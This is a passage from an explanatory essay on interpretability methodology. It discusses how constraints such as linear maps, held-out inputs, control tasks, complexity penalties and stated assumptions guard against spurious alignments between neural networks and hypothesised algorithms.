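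One could instead require that the map pick out "natural" parts of the system. Critics of Putnam suggested this for the rock, whose states A and B are arbitrary collections of moments. Chalmers doubts that anyone can define naturalness objectively enough. Geiger and colleagues add that control over the network cannot justify the requirement, since unnatural maps provide control too. They look for a justification in prediction, and expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system and task.

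### Requiring the match to hold on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation of a network should predict its behaviour in new situations. Researchers usually want to explain more than the behaviour they have tested, which is only a small sample. They often cannot list everything that a task includes, and they may want to know how the network's behaviour will change with further training.

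Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can then compare the two judgements. If she uses the both-equalities algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to do the task with shapes and arrows. It is reasonable to predict this only if her way of storing "same" and "different" extends to arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect that it does, because the states it picks out may be unrelated to how the system handles new objects.

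Geiger and colleagues cite some evidence that linear maps can find variables of this more useful kind. Jing Huang and others found in 2025 that variables located with linear maps helped predict whether language models would correctly answer altered versions of a task. One alteration gave the price in the price-range question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

A wrong algorithm can pass the test when the inputs are too limited. Suppose a network receives two bits, p and q, copies p into a hidden neuron and returns the copy. The proposed algorithm copies q instead, and we align its copy with the same hidden neuron. If we test only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), swapping the neuron's value between them always has the predicted effect, so the algorithm passes even though the network ignores q. Adding the input (1, 0) makes the algorithm fail, because the network returns 1 and the algorithm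 predicts 0.

Adding the condition that p and q are equal would prevent false predictions, but the explanation would still be wrong about which bit is the cause. We could also swap the input bits separately. If we copy only q from (1, 1) into (0, 0), the network still outputs 0, whereas the algorithm predicts 1. But this swap is the same as running the network on (0, 1), which is not a permitted input.

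Testing more inputs never removes the problem completely. Suppose we give Network 1 a fourth input, a serial number, and number the 1,000 possible triples of digits from 1 to 1,000. The network adds one to its answer if the serial number is above 1,000 and otherwise ignores it. The S-model passes every test on the 1,000 numbered triples but fails on (1, 2, 3) with serial number 1,001, because the network returns 7 instead of 6. Someone could build a similar exception for any finite set of inputs on which an algorithm fits.

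Success on n inputs doesn't guarantee success on the next one without an assumption about how the new input resembles the old ones. Testing on random held-out inputs can show whether the map has memorised its training data, but it only covers inputs of the same kind as that data. Testing on new names exposed the spurious match in an untrained Pythia model, but a parasite feature can pass such a test.

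### Comparing with untrained networks and control tasks

A high score means little unless we know what the same method would score when there is nothing to find. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn that even well-designed metrics can validate structure that is not meaningfully different from a random baseline. They note that automatically generated descriptions of a network's features can score highly even when the structure is random.

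An untrained network is one baseline, and the most flexible maps scored as well on untrained Pythia models as on trained ones. A much higher score on the trained network is more encouraging but doesn't prove the match is genuine, because training creates many directions that distinguish inputs or control outputs. An untrained network may simply lack the two directions required for a spurious match.

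A control task keeps the trained network and changes what the experimenter looks for. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the method for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To study whether a language model represents parts of speech, they also gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as

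selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy may reflect its own ability to memorise. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo, an early language model, linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but considerably more selective on its second, so the choice of measure affected which layer seemed to represent parts of speech better.

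The same calculation works for interchange interventions if the control is an algorithm that the network is known not to use. When Llama added two-digit numbers, maps could make a carry change the answer by any number from 2 to 9 on at least 96.6% of swaps, so selectivity would be at most 3.4 points even with a perfect score for the real carry. In the network trained to use the AND-first algorithm, with the OR-first algorithm as the control, selectivity is about 25 points with linear maps and close to zero with non-linear ones.

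Finding a good control is harder when nobody knows what the network does. The control should be about as difficult for the map as the real hypothesis, since any map will look selective if the control is much harder. The network also must not implement the control algorithm. Network 3 matches both the S-model and the T-model without any map, so using one as the control for the other would give a selectivity of zero even though both matches are exact.

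### Charging for the map's complexity

Researchers could also allow any map but demand more evidence when the map is complicated. In the label example, the flexible map performed the addition itself, so the match may be partly due to the map. The forum essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a related objection, arguing that the philosophical triviality arguments fail on grounds of computational complexity.

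Researchers disagreed about how to account for a probe's complexity. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that researchers should not restrict probes at all. If the aim is to measure how much information a representation contains about, say, parts of speech, a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate, so researchers should use the most accurate one they can find. But Pimentel and colleagues also pointed out that a representation computed from a sentence cannot contain more of this information than the sentence does. Every layer that preserves its input contains the same amount, so this measure is of little use for learning what the network has worked out.

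In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how much effort it takes to extract information from representations. Their measure is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version of the method, the receiver trains a probe on the labels received so far and uses it to predict the next batch. Better predictions mean the next labels take fewer bits to send, so the total is lower for a probe that learns quickly than for one that reaches the same accuracy only after seeing far more data.

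We could score alignment maps in the same way. Suppose the algorithm predicts "yes" or "no" with equal probability after each of a million swaps. Sending all the predictions without a map takes a million bits. A map that is at chance for the first 1,000 swaps and always right afterwards reduces this to about 1,000 bits. One that is at chance for the first 500,000 reduces it only to about 500,000 bits, although both maps end with an IIA of 100%.

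The two sides of the dispute were partly answering different questions. Researchers should use the best-performing probe to find out what information is present, and penalize effort to find out how accessible that information is. Pimentel and colleagues later proposed reporting the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, which avoids choosing a single weighting of the two. Researchers could do the same for alignment maps by plotting IIA against the number of layers in the map or the number of training swaps.

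Neither approach to probes tests whether the network uses the information. The linear map that reads Network 2's dead neuron is very simple, so a complexity penalty would barely affect it. Removing the neuron would not change the network's answers, which would show that the network does not use the information the map reads. Chalmers considered a similar requirement for physical systems, that the states in the mapping be causally relevant to what the system does. He doubted it would work in general, because an automaton can perform a complicated calculation and output zero whatever the result.

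### Keeping swaps close to ordinary states

If swapped states must stay close to those that ordinary inputs produce, a swap is less likely to succeed through a dormant neuron or a hidden pathway. This requirement also fits the purpose of the test, which is to find out how the network normally computes.

This constraint does little to limit unrestricted maps. In the label example, the coordinates 459, 123, 123 must represent activations that make the network return 12. We can choose activations almost identical to those for the ordinary input (4, 5, 3), for which the network already returns 12. If the network's later layers respond smoothly, tiny changes to these activations leave the answer unchanged, so we can assign as many combinations of labels as we need to different states nearby. Every swap then produces a state very close to an ordinary one, even though the map is still doing the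 addition.

Such a map would have to send almost identical activations to very different labels, so it would be hard to learn and unlikely to work on new inputs. The constraint is therefore more useful when combined with a limit on the map or a test on new inputs.

### Stating the assumptions

Each of these constraints leaves some assumption untested. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state such assumptions explicitly, as economists do when they make causal claims. They ask researchers to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions it needs. For each core assumption, researchers should provide a test, an analysis of what would change if it were false, or a description of the evidence that would count against it. They should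 also discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

According to Lin and Liu, DAS assumes that the correspondence between network and algorithm holds under intervention and that gradient descent has found a genuine alignment instead of an artefact. They argue that a high IIA tests neither assumption, because the optimiser may have learned a spurious alignment.

An audit meant to show that researchers seldom disclose such assumptions examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section devoted to the assumptions, although six discussed them in part. The audit used one coder and a deliberately chosen set of papers, so its result is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Some of its codes are also debatable. For example, it records no test that could have refuted the Alpaca study's conclusions, but that study ran its method on a network with random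 weights and tested its alignments on changed prompts.

A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this is weak evidence because its two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. Between 19 and 26 of the papers, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved, treated a performance measure as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two.

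Joshi and colleagues propose a similar disclosure, in which researchers specify the quantity they are trying to measure, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. They illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosing assumptions could become a formality, and suggest that reviewers distinguish substantive assumptions from boilerplate. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that authors who avoid causal language need not follow the protocol. Jørgensen and colleagues give a further reason for disclosure, suggesting that successful science often relies on unstated conventions about which actions count as which interventions, and that these conventions make causal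 claims testable.

| Constraint | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Only linear maps or rotations | Most maps that carry out the algorithm themselves | Linear maps that use a dead neuron; some parasite features |
| Success on new inputs | Maps that memorise particular inputs | Parasite features that work for new words; algorithms that fail only on kinds of input nobody tested |
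| Comparison with untrained networks | Maps that succeed on random structure | Spurious matches that need directions created by training |
| Control tasks | Kinds of map that fit almost any algorithm | Spurious matches that are easier to learn than the control |
| A charge for complexity | Maps that need a great deal of training data or many parameters | Simple maps that use information the network ignores |
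| Swaps close to ordinary states | Many matches that rely on dormant neurons or hidden pathways | Flexible maps that place each swap beside an ordinary state with the right answer |
| Stated assumptions | No match directly, but readers can see what would refute the claim | Spurious matches whose assumptions seem plausible and remain untested |
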